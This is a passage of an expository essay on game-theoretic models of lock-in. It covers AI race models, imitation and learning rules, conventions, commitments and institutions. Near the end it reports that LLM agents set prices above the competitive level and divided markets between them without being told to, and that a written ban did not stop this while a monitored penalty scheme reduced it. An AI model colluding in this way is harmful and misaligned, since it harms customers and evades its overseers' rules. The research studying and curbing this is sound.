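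*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is the dominant strategy. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate its benefits and overlook that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. The payoff table of a game where both sides choose once and simultaneously cannot include this effect, because neither side can react to the other's choice.

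### A nine-round race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reduces the race to a game that pairs of people could play online for money. Each player runs a company and chooses Safe or Unsafe in every round without seeing the rival's choice. Later sections report how people and language models played the game.

| | Payoff if rival is Safe | Payoff if rival is Unsafe | Steps forward |
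|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

These payoffs are calculated by dividing a benefit of 4 between the companies in proportion to their speed, then subtracting 1 from a Safe company's share for its precautions. The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

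The company with more steps at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each. A company that wins or ties then risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings, including the prize. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in a third of its rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything. A company that finishes behind faces no setback and keeps its payoffs from the rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%.

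Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A company that also always chooses Safe earns 9 from the rounds and half the prize, or 59 in total. One that always chooses Unsafe earns 21.6 from the rounds and the whole prize, or 121.6 before allowing for setbacks. One that chooses Unsafe only once earns 10.4 from the rounds and the whole prize, or 110.4 before setbacks, and takes on a ninth of the maximum risk. The table shows average earnings after allowing for setbacks.

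| Maximum risk | Always Safe | One Unsafe round | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

At the two higher risks, a company that constantly cuts corners does badly, but one that takes a single shortcut does very well. The shortcut adds only 1.4 to the company's payoffs from the rounds. Nearly all its value comes from putting the company half a step ahead, so that it wins the whole prize instead of half. The rival's earnings drop from 59 to 8.6, although it did nothing differently.

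The rule for awarding the prize matters more here than the reward for speed. Suppose the companies divided the 100 in proportion to their steps, and a setback could strike any company that had chosen Unsafe. A company that chose Unsafe in one round would then earn about 61, 58 and 56 at the three maximum risks, which barely beats Always Safe at the lowest risk and loses to it at the other two. When the winner takes the whole prize, even the smallest lead is worth a gamble, so a company that chooses Safe in eight rounds out of nine still has a strong reason to choose Unsafe in the remaining one.

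### When payoffs allow lock-in

If each player has a strictly dominant strategy, the players end up in the same place whatever happened earlier, as in the archive of unchecked AI summaries. Lock-in in the full sense is then impossible. In the RAND race, each player has such a strategy when the shared cost is 1. When it is 3, earlier events can determine whether the players end up in restraint or acceleration. Increasing returns can also produce several end states, as in Arthur's model of two technologies.

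In Fernández Domingos and Han's race model, if companies can only be always Safe or always Unsafe, the only equilibrium is everyone being Unsafe when the maximum risk is below 51.5%, and everyone being Safe when it is above 92.1%. Between those values, both are equilibria. If companies meet at random and copy successful ones, then at a maximum risk of 60% the population becomes entirely Safe only if more than about 68% of companies start out Safe. At 90%, about 3% is enough. Lock-in to unsafe development is therefore possible at both levels of risk, but at 90% it requires almost every company to start out Unsafe.

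This changes when companies have more options. Fernández Domingos and Han add a strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. Against a company that is always Safe, it makes exactly one Unsafe move, which the table above shows to be very profitable, so Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three maximum risks. They also add a strategy that starts Safe and then copies, which is harder to exploit because it makes up the lost half step in the following round. With all four strategies available, equilibrium play is entirely Unsafe at maximum risks of 10% and 60% and entirely Safe at 90%. The 60% and 90% cases each had two possible end states and now have one, although the payoff rules are the same. The next section covers which of these strategies spread.

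Assumptions about harm can also remove an end state. In the RAND model, the full harm occurs as soon as one country accelerates, so a second country that follows adds none. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however large the harm is. Suppose instead that the harm is 3 when one country accelerates and 6 when both do. A country whose rival accelerates would then get 0 by following and 1 by keeping to the baseline pace. The baseline pace becomes the dominant strategy, and the countries can no longer get stuck in a race. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed harm among their model's limitations.

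### Who races, who gets hurt and what winning brings

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. If companies set their own pace, the model has more players, and how they divide resources starts to matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with showing that splitting an industry into more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

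More players can also increase the temptation to cheat. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extends the nine-round race to as many as five companies, which still share a benefit of 4 per round and a single prize. If all five always choose Safe, each loses 0.2 per round but receives a fifth of the prize, earning about 18 in total. If one company instead chooses Unsafe once, it takes the whole prize and earns about 90 on average, even at a maximum risk of 90%. With two companies, choosing Unsafe once raises earnings from 59 to 99.

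A player's best choice can reverse depending on whether the harm is private or shared. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend a focus on private risk by arguing that many of the worst dangers of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a misaligned AGI would harm both the winner and the loser.

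A company has more reason to hold back when a setback harms only the company that suffers it, because finishing behind then offers protection. Suppose the maximum risk in the nine-round race is 95% and the rival always plays Unsafe. A Safe company finishes behind, faces no setback and earns 5.4, while an Unsafe one would earn 3.4 on average. If one setback wiped out both companies, the Safe company would average only 0.27 and would do better to play Unsafe too.

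Much also depends on whether the winner can keep rivals out afterwards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and warns that fear of falling behind could push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) says the winner might not take everything, because several actors could reach advanced AI at about the same time, or spies and independent researchers could spread the knowledge. Rivals might also intervene before anyone wins. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. The threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent a monopoly, whereas in Root's model sabotage is the bad outcome.

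Modellers can make the winner's advantage adjustable instead of assuming its size. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to choose a moratorium over a race. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard choose between the two. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* ranges from 0, when both get the same payoff, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. Enmity has the same role in Armstrong's model.

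All these races end when somebody wins, which is when the lock-in of power would begin. The models can show how players get stuck in racing, but the modeller assumes the winner's lasting dominance by including it in the prize. To study that dominance, the modeller has to continue the simulation past the finish. For example, if the winner of one nine-round race starts the next one half a step ahead and always chooses Unsafe, no rival can catch up, because nobody moves faster than 1.5 steps per round. Its dominance would then last until a setback, and the modeller would have to decide whether a setback also removes the head start.

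In these races, AI is something the players compete to build, but a modeller can also make AI systems players with their own payoffs. People and AI systems could then face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side expects an attack and does better to strike first, although both would gain from peace. Han, Leibo and colleagues note that models usually treat artificial agents as independent, but a company's agents may act together. If one company owns a hundred agents that are stuck on an inferior protocol, it can switch them all at once, which removes the coordination problem that kept them there.

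### Alternatives to winner-takes-all races

Han, who helped write several of these race models, also criticises them. Han, Leibo and colleagues accept that AI development often gives successful companies a large advantage, but object that existing models concentrate on arms races with a single winner. Open and proprietary AI models may continue to coexist, with different specialities and prices. A simulation would represent this by dividing the prize, as in the proportional version above, or by running separate races for separate markets.

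Han, Leibo and colleagues also want models of cooperation between laboratories. Their examples include shared safety benchmarks, joint "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extraordinary AI profits more widely. They ask when such schemes would reduce competitive pressure. In the nine-round race, sharing the prize would do so only if the winner gave away almost half of it. At a maximum risk of 60%, a company that hands over 30 of its 100 points still averages 75 from one Unsafe round, against 59 from staying Safe. The Unsafe round stops being the better choice only when the winner keeps less than about 53 points, because a tied company already receives 50.

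They also complain that race models leave out society. Users decide whether to trust an AI system with their health or money, and a well-publicised failure could change what developers gain from speed. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own model, which doesn't account for the possibility that accelerated development might cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would stall progress and reduce the advantage of being first.

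## Choosing how actors adapt

A payoff table shows what an actor would gain by changing its choice. A simulation also needs a rule for when and how actors change, and this rule largely determines how long a population stays in a state once it settles there.

### Four adjustment rules

Under the replicator rule from the first section, a strategy's share grows when it pays more than the average. Mathematicians usually write the rule for continuous time:

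rate of change of *x* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

Here *x* is the strategy's share, *f* is its payoff and *f̄* is the population's average payoff. In the game with two message protocols, if 40% of companies use X, then X's payoff is 0.8 and the average is 0.68, so X's share grows by about 5 percentage points per unit of time. The rule requires very little of the actors, since successful strategies spread because others copy them or because the companies that use them grow. But it assumes a population so large that chance has no effect, and a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Any state in which everyone does the same thing is therefore absorbing, even if a single innovator could overturn it.

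Models of smaller populations often use pairwise copying. At each step the program picks an actor at random and compares its payoff, *f*_B, with the payoff *f*_A of another randomly chosen actor. The first actor copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*_A − *f*_B))).

This is called the Fermi rule, because physicists use a formula of the same shape for electrons. The selection strength β determines how much payoffs matter. If the other actor earns 1 more, the chance of copying is 50% when β is 0 and 88% when β is 2. Actors can also copy someone who is doing worse, with a 12% chance when β is 2 and the other actor earns 1 less. An actor instead picks a strategy at random with a small probability μ, called the mutation rate, so strategies that have died out can return.

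Under best reply, an actor looks at what the others are doing now and chooses the action with the highest payoff in response. Modellers usually add a small probability of error, which can represent a slip, an experiment or a newcomer who doesn't know the custom. Actors need to know the payoffs and the current share of actors making each choice, but they don't need to predict what others will do next. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, considers imitation more suitable for actors who lack this information or find it hard to work out the best choice.

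An actor using reinforcement learning needs no knowledge of the game or of other actors. *The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia* (Norman, 2003) describes models of this kind, in which an actor is more likely to repeat an action the higher its past payoffs. In a simple version, each option has a score, and the actor adds every payoff to the score of the option that produced it, then chooses options in proportion to their scores. If two options both start at 10 and the first yields a payoff of 3, the actor has a 57% chance of choosing it in the next round. If both scores had already reached 100, the same payoff would raise that chance to only 51%. Because later payoffs change the chances less, early luck has a lasting effect. The rule suits software that observes only its own results, but it leaves out what a company could learn by watching its rivals.

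### Conventions that errors can break

The economist Peyton Young studied how errors affect a convention, a state in which everyone expects the same choice and makes it. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), different people play the same coordination game over many rounds. Each player looks at a sample of recent games and chooses a best reply. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz 2010) explains why a convention is absorbing if nobody makes mistakes. Once all the games in the players' records show the same choice, every sample does too, so nobody has a reason to try another.

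Because actors occasionally make mistakes, no convention lasts forever. Young showed that when mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one convention, which he called stochastically stable. Kandori, Mailath and Rob reached a similar result for a finite population in which random changes can occur in every period (*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, *Econometrica*, 1993).

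A population of ten is small enough to calculate. When two actors are matched, each gains 3 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. All ten start each period with the same choice, and each then switches by mistake with probability 5%. All ten then revise at once, choosing the best reply to the shares in the whole population. If *x* is the share on A, the expected gain is 3*x* from choosing A and 2(1 − *x*) from choosing B, so A is better when *x* is above 40%.

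To leave B, the population therefore needs at least five errors in the same period. The chance of that is about 1 in 16,000, so B lasts about 16,000 periods on average. To leave A, it needs at least seven, which takes about 12 million periods on average. In the long run, the population spends about 99.9% of its time on A, wherever it started.

In this example the convention that lasts longer is also the better one, but that need not be so, as Bokrantz illustrates with a stag hunt. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hares get 2 each. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the one hunting hares gets 3. A hunter with no idea what the other will do should choose hares, which yield 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for the stag. Game theorists call hares the risk-dominant choice. In two-by-two games like this one, Young's long-run convention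 is the risk-dominant one, even if everyone would be better off with the other convention.

With ten hunters and the same 5% error rate, four errors are enough to end the stag convention, and this happens after about 970 periods on average. Restoring it takes seven errors and about 12 million periods. A population can therefore lose a good convention fairly quickly and then be stuck with a worse one for a very long time.

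The adjustment rule also affects which convention actors reach. Weidenholzer describes models in which actors imitate whoever is most successful. These models often arrive at the convention with the higher payoff, because imitators copy the successful stag hunters they see without weighing the risk of hunting alone. Experiments with people offer some evidence about which adjustment rule to use. In *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, Crawford (1995) built a model of learning to explain why the equilibrium players reached in laboratory games varied systematically with the payoff rule.

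### How long the long run is

Exit times grow extremely fast with population size. The table repeats the example of A and B for larger populations, still with an error rate of 5%.

| Actors | Errors needed to leave B | Average periods on B | Errors needed to leave A | Average periods on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 16,000 | 7 | 12 million |
| 20 | 9 | 5 million | 13 | 1.5 trillion |
| 50 | 21 | 130 trillion | 31 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
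| 100 | 41 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 61 | 2 × 10⁵² |

Every ten additional actors multiply the time on B by roughly 300. About 40% of the actors must still err in the same period, which becomes far less likely as the number of actors grows.

Sandholm (1998) makes this point in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, using a game with the same payoffs as the two protocols. Suppose 200 companies all use the inferior protocol Y, and each experiments with X 10% of the time. More than a third would have to experiment at the same time to move the population to X. That takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ periods on average, or 200 billion years if a period lasts one second. Sandholm adds that if the population grows even very slowly and experiments are rare enough, it will probably keep its first convention forever. Unless the population is small and fixed in size, he recommends predicting the outcome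 from the starting shares instead of the long-run result.

The inferior convention can therefore last long enough to be permanent for practical purposes, even though the population will eventually leave it. In the example with ten actors, a population on B has a 94% chance of still being there after 1,000 periods, but almost no chance of staying there without a break for a million. A researcher who simulated 1,000 periods would find lock-in, while one who simulated a million would find that the population always escapes.

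### Neighbours and stepping stones

These waiting times apply when everyone is equally likely to deal with everyone else. Most companies deal mainly with a few partners, and the economist Glenn Ellison showed that this can greatly shorten the wait. Sandholm illustrates Ellison's argument with twelve players in a circle who each interact only with their two neighbors.

Suppose twelve companies all use protocol Y. A company with one neighbour on each protocol earns an average of 1 from X and 0.5 from Y, so it prefers X. If two adjacent companies switch to X by mistake, each has a reason to stay with X because the other uses it, and the companies on either side of them switch too. X spreads to four companies, then six, and reaches all twelve after five rounds. At an error rate of 5%, two adjacent companies make this mistake in the same round about once in 35 rounds. If every company dealt equally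 with all the others, five would have to switch by mistake in the same round for X to take over, which happens about once in 5,400 rounds.

Two adjacent errors are enough to spread X around a circle of any size, even one with a million members. Reversing the change is much harder, because X spreads again as long as two neighbours still use it. The convention that spreads this way is the risk-dominant (safer) one, so local interaction frees a population from an inferior convention only if the better one is also safer. In a circle of stag hunters, two adjacent hunters who switched to hares would spread the worse convention just as efficiently.

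This can change if players can also use both conventions, as a person might learn two languages. Sandholm discusses a variant in which doing so deducts a fixed amount from the player's payoff. In his example, two players each get 5 if both choose Up and 2 if both choose Down. If they choose differently, the one who chose Up gets nothing and the other gets 4. A player with one neighbour using each convention would normally choose Down, which gives an average of 3, against 2.5 for Up. Using both gives 3.5 before the deduction, so it is the best choice if the deduction is less than 0.5. Once both neighbours can use Up, the player can drop Down and avoid the deduction. For AI systems, this suggests that a cheap translator between protocols could matter more than persuading companies to switch.

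In *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (2000), Ellison also showed that populations change faster when they can move in small steps between intermediate resting states. Suppose ten actors each err 5% of the time. If a change requires six errors in one period, it will happen about once in 363,000 periods. If the population can rest after every two errors, each step takes about 12 periods and the whole change takes about 35, provided nobody slips back.

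Norman found that switching costs can create such resting states, even though people usually blame these costs for lock-in. Suppose each switch costs 0.6 in the example with A and B. When three, four or five of the ten actors are on A, no actor gains enough from switching to cover the cost, so the population stays where it is. Three errors are now enough to move the population from B into this range, and further errors can move it on to A. The average time to leave B falls from about 16,000 periods to about 170.

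The effect does not always hold. Norman found that when switching costs varied between actors and over time, the costs made the two extreme states harder to leave. They still shortened the wait if the average cost was below a certain threshold and the population was large enough.

### What the errors depend on

In the worked examples so far, actors have erred equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that the results depend mostly on this assumption. Errors that represent experiments should be rarer when people are already doing well, and errors that represent miscalculations should be more common in complicated situations.

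In Bergin and Lipman's example, one convention gives everyone a payoff of 8 and the other gives everyone 6, but the second is risk-dominant. With equal error rates, a population spends nearly all its time on the second convention. Bergin and Lipman then let actors who are on or near the better convention err with probability ε^*a* instead of ε. If *a* is 2, an error rate of 5% drops to 0.25%. With any *a* above 1.5, a large population instead spends nearly all its time on the better convention as errors become rarer. They prove more generally that, for any stable outcome of the model without errors, a modeller can find small error rates that make it the long-run outcome.

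The same change can reverse the result in the ten-actor example. Suppose companies on B have contracts that punish experiments, so they err only 1% of the time, while companies on A still err 5% of the time. The population now takes about 41 million periods on average to leave B and 12 million to leave A, so it spends 77% of its time on B, the inferior convention. If both error rates then fall in the same proportion, the population spends most of its time on A again once companies on A err less than about 2.6% of the time. Bergin and Lipman note that a fixed ratio between error rates does not affect which convention prevails as errors approach zero, but real actors never reach that limit, so the ratio still matters.

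A small change in how actors collect information can have a large effect. Bokrantz describes Sjaak Hurkens's version of Young's model, in which a player may draw the same past game several times. A single mistake can then fill a player's whole sample and may be enough to overturn a convention, so neither convention dominates in the long run.

Local interaction makes the results less sensitive to such choices. Weidenholzer cites work arguing that, in a large enough population of neighbours, the risk-dominant convention wins whatever the pattern of errors, because a small group can always start it spreading. When everyone interacts with everyone, the same payoffs can produce lock-in or none, depending on the error rule and the time horizon. A population on B is almost certain to leave it at some point in a million periods if the error rate is 5%, but has a 98% chance of being there at the end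 if the error rate on B is 1%. A researcher who reports lock-in from such a model should say where the error rate came from and repeat the runs with other rates.

### Which strategies spread in the AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han applied the Fermi rule to the nine-round race from the previous section. Companies can use Always Safe, Always Unsafe, or either of the two copying strategies, Conditionally Safe (which starts Safe) and Conditionally Antisocial Safe (which starts Unsafe). Fernández Domingos and Han calculated what each strategy earns on average against each of the others, using 10,000 simulated races for every pairing that involves copying. They then calculated how often each strategy would appear in the long run in a population of 100 companies, with β = 2 and μ = 0.02.

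| Maximum risk | Dominant strategy |
|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe |
| 60% | Conditionally Antisocial Safe |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe |

Two companies that both use Conditionally Antisocial Safe play Unsafe in every round, as do two that use Always Unsafe. The strategies differ only against a safer rival. At a maximum risk of 60%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe does much better against Always Safe, because it plays Unsafe once and then copies its rival's Safe moves, whereas Always Unsafe keeps adding to its risk of a setback. At 10%, that extra risk hardly matters, and Always Unsafe has the advantage against Conditionally Safe because it stays half a step ahead. Conditionally Antisocial Safe and Conditionally Safe instead take turns playing Unsafe, so they tie whenever the race has an even number of rounds.

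At 90%, companies do far worse when both play Unsafe. Two companies that start Unsafe and copy each other average about 7 each over nine rounds, whereas two that start Safe earn 59 each. Conditionally Safe also does better than Always Safe against aggressive rivals, because it responds to their first Unsafe move.

The difference between the dominant strategies at 10% and 60% would matter to a regulator, even though both populations look equally reckless. If an inspector forced every company to play Safe for one round, companies that copy their rivals would keep playing Safe, but Always Unsafe companies would go back to playing Unsafe in the next round. Unsafe development at 60% would therefore fail the test of whether actors return to a state after being forced out of it.

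These predictions depend on β being high. When one strategy earns 50 points more than another, a company is almost certain to copy it if β is 2, but the chance is only 62% if β is 0.01. With β at 0.01 and μ at 0.05, the population spreads more evenly across the four strategies. These noisier settings also fit human players better.

Researchers can't detect lock-in from the long-run shares either, because mutation makes those shares independent of where the population started. To test whether companies can get stuck, they would have to start populations from different mixtures of the four strategies and measure how long each takes to change.

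### Pricing programs that learn

The best-known simulations of reinforcement learners in a market concern price-fixing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simulated firms set prices with Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the long-term profit from charging each price in each situation, which here means the prices all firms charged in the previous round. After every round, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

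new *Q* = (1 − *w*) × old *Q* + *w* × (profit + δ × best *Q* in the new situation)

The weight *w* determines how quickly the program learns, and δ determines how much future profit counts. If the old estimate is 100, the profit is 6 and the best estimate in the new situation is 105, then with *w* = 0.1 and δ = 0.95 the new estimate is about 100.6. The programs often try random prices at first, but do so less often over time.

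After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and had no instructions to collude. To test whether they had simply learned badly, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to about their earlier levels. The price war usually made the original cut unprofitable.

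The programs returned to high prices after being forced off them, so high prices passed the test that Unsafe play at 60% would fail. The simulations are less informative about exit time, because by then the programs had almost stopped experimenting and, as with Young's conventions, actors who no longer make errors stay where they are.

Later studies suggest that prices can stay high without punishment. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) examines programs that ignore future profits and so have no reason to punish. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged could still end up close to monopoly prices. When they also calculated what other prices would have earned, they priced competitively. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves that high prices can also arise when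 one seller uses a standard type of learning algorithm and another then optimises against it, even if neither algorithm contains a threat. A forced price cut can therefore show that programs have learned to retaliate, but programs that never retaliate may also keep prices high.

The long training period was another reason to doubt that Q-learning results applied to real markets, since few firms would let a program experiment for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave LLM agents a record of past prices and profits and asked them to set the next price. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how much more. Firms could therefore try to end the high prices by rewriting a few sentences, but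 they have little reason to because they profit from those prices, and the customers who pay them cannot edit the instructions.

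## Adding commitments and institutions that can change

The actors in the previous sections change only their own moves. Real companies and governments also make promises about future moves and set up bodies that enforce rules and sometimes rewrite them. Adding promises and rules to a simulation can remove lock-in, because a promise may let two companies leave a race that neither wants. It can also create lock-in, because a promise that nobody can break may stay in force after the reasons for it are gone.

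### A promise as an extra move

A commitment is an announced restriction on an actor's own future choices, with some penalty for breaking it. To add one to a game, the modeller adds an earlier round in which each player decides whether to commit. The modeller then sets how much making the commitment reduces a player's payoff, how large the penalty for breaking it is, and how likely a breach is to be detected.

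The two analysts from the first section share an archive of AI-written summaries. Each earns 3 if both check their summaries and 1 if neither does. If only one checks, that analyst earns nothing and the other earns 5. In this version, they can first sign a pledge to check. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and the paperwork lowers each analyst's payoff by 0.5. An analyst who breaks the pledge is caught with probability *q* and then incurs a penalty *F*.

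If Ben keeps his word, Ana gains 5 − 3 = 2 by breaking hers and pays *qF* on average. She therefore keeps it if

*qF* > 2.

In general, keeping a promise is the better choice when the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it. If the penalty is 5, more than 40% of breaches must be detected. At a detection rate of 50%, the expected penalty is 2.5, so both analysts check, and each ends up with 2.5 after the paperwork, compared with 1 without a pledge. At 10%, the expected penalty is 0.5. Both break the pledge and end up with 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so analysts who foresee this will not sign.

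In a winner-takes-all race, the penalty for breaking a promise may have to be nearly as large as the prize. In the nine-round race from the earlier section on payoffs, a single Unsafe round raised a company's average earnings from 59 to 103 when the maximum risk was 60% and the rival always played Safe. If both companies had promised to play Safe and an inspector detected half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 88 points, when the prize is 100. If the inspector can take only what the company has earned, no penalty will be large enough unless the inspector detects at least 43% of breaches. A model that allows unlimited fines can therefore make promises look more reliable than they are.

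### Voluntary pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the many-round race between safe and unsafe developers. Before a race starts, each of two developers can offer to work safely, which slightly lowers its payoff in each round. The pledge binds them only if both offer. A developer who breaks it is slowed down, either by the other developer, who then slows down too, or by an outside institution. Developers who never pledged can work unsafely without penalty.

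| Strategy | Offers to pledge | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Punishing partner** | Yes | Safe if both pledge, otherwise unsafe; punishes a partner who breaks the pledge |
| **Lenient partner** | Yes | Safe if both pledge, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| **Cheat** | Yes | Always unsafe |
| **Open risk-taker** | No | Always unsafe |
| **Independent safe developer** | No | Always safe |

In Han and colleagues' model, the pledge works because a developer who refuses it loses the gain from being the only one to work unsafely. Suppose the prize is 10,000, safe developers need 100 rounds to finish, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and a winner who always worked unsafely has a 60% chance of losing everything. Two safe developers earn 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones average about 31. If only one works unsafely, it averages 61 and the safe one gets 0.6, so without pledges this is a prisoner's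 dilemma. But a punishing partner works unsafely against anyone who refuses to pledge, so the refuser averages 31 instead of 61. Two such partners earn 51 each, minus the cost of pledging.

Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would prevail among 100 developers who copy successful peers. Open risk-takers dominated when the risk was low, partners who punish when it was intermediate, and independent safe developers when it was high. In each case, the result was close to the best outcome for the developers as a group. At high risk, developers have good reason to work safely without a pledge and can save its cost.

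Penalties without pledges did worse. When punishers lost little and punishment was effective, penalties discouraged unsafe work even at risks so low that developers would have earned more by working unsafely. When punishers lost a lot, unsafe work remained common at many intermediate risks. Results were similar when an institution imposed the penalties, and when partners imposed them under much weaker or stronger selection.

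How much punishing slows the punisher matters because the punisher is also racing. In the version with the smaller slowdown, the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher soon overtakes the cheat. In the other version, the punisher stops completely and the cheat still finishes first. Some cheats survived in that version.

These results depend on every breach being visible, which amounts to setting *q* at 100%. They also leave out small breaches. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, acknowledges that its race models include only the extremes of safe and unsafe development. So a developer in these models can't keep a pledge for most of the race and break it once, which was the most tempting move in the nine-round race. The calculation of what is best counts only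 the developers' earnings, as in the earlier race model.

### How a promise can trap people

Suppose two companies have to agree on one safety standard, and each has designed its own. The company whose standard they adopt gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both wait and negotiate, they reach a compromise worth 2 to each. Either company can instead immediately bind itself to accept only its own standard.

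| | Second company commits now | Second company waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First company commits now** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **First company waits** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

A company does better by committing whenever it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to commit. This gives each a reason to hurry, which leads to a commitment race. In the equilibrium where both companies behave alike, each commits half the time. Both therefore commit a quarter of the time, which leaves them with incompatible promises and no standard. Each company's average payoff is 1.5, compared with 2 if both had waited.

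A deadlocked company can get 1 instead of 0 by giving in, so it will hold out only if the penalty for breaking its promise is greater than 1. A smaller penalty would have been useless, because the rival would have known that the company would give in. Any commitment strong enough to win the bargain is therefore also strong enough to keep both companies in a deadlock. This is lock-in in the full sense, because the outcome they get stuck in depends on who committed and when.

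A small change to the program removes the deadlock by letting the companies release each other from their promises by mutual consent. They can then return to the compromise. A modeller who leaves out that option needs a reason, such as a promise built into software that neither company can change.

Promises can also bind people who had no part in making them. Suppose a government adopts a rule and attaches a penalty of 20 points to repealing it. Conditions later change, and each government would now gain 1 point per round without the rule. A government that expects to hold office for ten rounds would gain 10 points by repealing the rule but lose 20, so it keeps the rule, and its successors do the same for the same reason. Over ten terms, these governments together give up 100 points to avoid a single penalty of 20.

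A simulation can show this only if actors are replaced over time and the newcomers inherit old promises. The modeller also has to decide when a promise expires and who can waive it. MacAskill's example of a constitution enforced by AI is an extreme case because the founders leave nobody for a later generation to renegotiate with.

### What the players can do about the rules

An institution is a rule together with whatever monitors, enforces or changes it. Modellers can fix the rule in the program, make the regulator a player with its own payoffs, or let the players change the rule. Only a model in which players can change the rule can show it becoming entrenched. A fixed rule lasts because the modeller gave nobody the power to repeal it, and a regulator with its own payoffs may stop enforcing a rule but cannot change it.

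To show entrenchment, a model needs a period when players can change a rule and a reason why changing it later becomes harder. Suppose repeal takes a majority, and a rule's supporters start with 40% of the votes. The other voters let the rule pass because it seems harmless, but it gives the supporters another two percentage points of the vote each year. Its opponents can repeal it at first, but after five years the supporters have half the votes and can block repeal. Ending the yearly gain then would not make repeal possible, because the supporters keep the votes they have already gained. If the modeller had made the rule permanent from the start, it would have lasted just as long, but the simulation could not have shown when repeal stopped being possible.

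### Fixed rules for colluding AI firms

An experiment with language models shows how much can be learned from fixed rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents run two competing firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Each firm could make two goods. In earlier research, LLM agents had divided this kind of market between them, with each firm dominating one good.

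Some pairs of firms played without rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. A third group played under a "governance graph", a public list of the positions a firm can hold (active, warned, fined, suspended) and the permitted moves between them. An automatic monitor checked the public market data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating the market for a good. A second program then warned, fined or suspended firms, and restored them to good standing if they improved. The three levels of fine were 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

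Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based the design on the same condition as above, that the expected penalty should at least equal the gain from colluding. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit in a round from 700 to 800. The lowest fine would be 280, so it would deter a firm that expected to be fined in more than 36% of the rounds in which it colluded.

They ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs.

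| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score, from 0 to 4** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average score for all six pairings of models. The written ban had little effect overall, and under it the score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60. A ban with no penalty does not reduce the gain from collusion. *Institutional AI*, a companion theory paper (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), argues more generally that training and prompts are not enough, and that designers should make compliance each agent's best response. The graph did not fully deter collusion. The program still imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty.

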